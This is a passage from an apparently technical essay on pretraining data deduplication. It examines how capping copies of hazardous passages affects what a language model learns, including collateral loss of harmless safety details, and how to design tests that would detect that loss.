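Deduplication also changes how often the model sees everything else. The training run covered about 5% of the original corpus but 37% of the version with one copy of each piece. With even sampling, a sentence with three copies in the original corpus would appear 0.14 times on average before deduplication and 0.37 times after. Only sentences with eight or more copies would appear less often after deduplication. A strict cap on the whole corpus can therefore increase exposure to a hazardous sentence that has few copies. Pythia's extra half pass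 had this effect on pages without duplicates.

### Capping only hazardous passages

Suppose a corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains 10,000 hazardous passages of 100 tokens, each appearing 50 times. They make up 50 million tokens, or 0.0005% of the corpus. Keeping only one copy of each passage should have no visible effect on average scores. O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8% of the documents from their main corpus, and general scores barely changed.

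The cap would not improve the model either. In the experiments by Hernandez and colleagues and by Chudnovsky and colleagues, repetition did the most damage when repeated text made up 10% or more of the training tokens. That is at least 20,000 times the share of the hazardous passages in this example. A cap on hazardous text therefore has to be justified by safety alone, not by the efficiency gains from ordinary deduplication.

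Any side effects would probably stay within the field that the hazardous details belong to. When Li and colleagues replaced new mathematical text with repeats, keeping the total amount of mathematics and web text the same, the model's loss on news articles and scientific papers hardly changed. The harm within the repeated field varied. Four passes over a quarter as much mathematics were almost as good as one pass over all of it, but repeated Wikipedia text became a poor substitute for new text after more than two passes. Encyclopedia articles contain many separate facts, and repeating some of them can't make up for leaving out the rest.

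The facts at risk are harmless details that appear in the same passages as hazardous ones, because a cap affects both under the same conditions. For example, the Corvane manual might also give the temperature at which the glue starts to smoke, which a mechanic needs to know to work safely. If 50 sites copied the manual and nobody described the press in their own words, a cap of one copy makes the model less likely to learn any number in the manual, including that temperature. If hundreds of people have described the press in their own words, the cap hardly affects either kind of detail.

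This problem is especially likely to affect specialist reference text. People copy dosing tables, laboratory standards and chemical safety sheets word for word because a small change could cause an accident. A hazard classifier may also flag them because they share vocabulary with dangerous instructions. Lee and colleagues point out that removing repeated strings can strip the attribution from a text and leave the content. Safety warnings could be lost in the same way. A standard warning may appear on thousands of pages, each with a different procedure, so a program that deletes repeats would remove most copies of the warning and keep the procedures.

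A corpus-wide cap strict enough to stop a model from learning rare hazardous details would also affect equally rare details on any other subject. Capping only selected passages avoids most of these side effects, provided the developer selects the passages accurately. The developer could reduce the side effects further by capping only the sentences that contain hazardous values and leaving the rest of each page at its normal frequency.

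### Tests that would reveal the loss

Broad benchmarks are likely to miss such losses because few of their questions depend on the affected facts. Suppose 100 of a test's 10,000 questions depend on details that the cap made rarer. If accuracy on those 100 falls from 60% to 30%, the overall score drops by only 0.3 percentage points, which would look like chance because the standard error of a score around 60% is about 0.5 points. A separate test with 500 questions about the affected details would show a fall of 30 points, with a standard error of about 3.

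The way researchers choose benchmarks makes this problem worse. Penedo and colleagues picked tests for FineWeb on which small models already scored above chance, improved steadily during training and gave similar results from run to run. Those requirements are sensible for comparing datasets with little compute, but they tend to exclude questions about rare facts, which small models can seldom answer. Several of the chosen tests measure common sense, for example by asking for the most plausible end to a story. Multiple-choice questions can also hide a loss of knowledge, because a model that can no longer produce an exact value may still be able to rule out the wrong options.

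A better test would compare two models whose training differs only in the cap. It would ask for exact values without offering options, in several wordings, and report accuracy separately for facts that appear in few, some and many documents. The questions should cover three groups:

- the details that the cap is meant to suppress,
- harmless details from the same passages and the same field,
- details from unrelated fields that are equally rare.

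If accuracy falls only in the first group, the cap is working as intended. If it also falls in the second, the developer has flagged too much text or needs to cap individual sentences instead of whole passages. A fall in the third group would suggest a more general problem, such as a change in the mix of training text.

Small models may not learn real rare facts even without a cap, so these facts make poor test material. Invented manuals, like those used for choosing a cap, avoid this problem. The developer could mark some of the settings in each manual as "hazardous" and others as harmless. One model would train on many copies of the manuals, and the other on a version with the cap applied. There must be enough copies for the uncapped model to learn most of the settings, or the comparison can't show how much knowledge is lost because of the cap.
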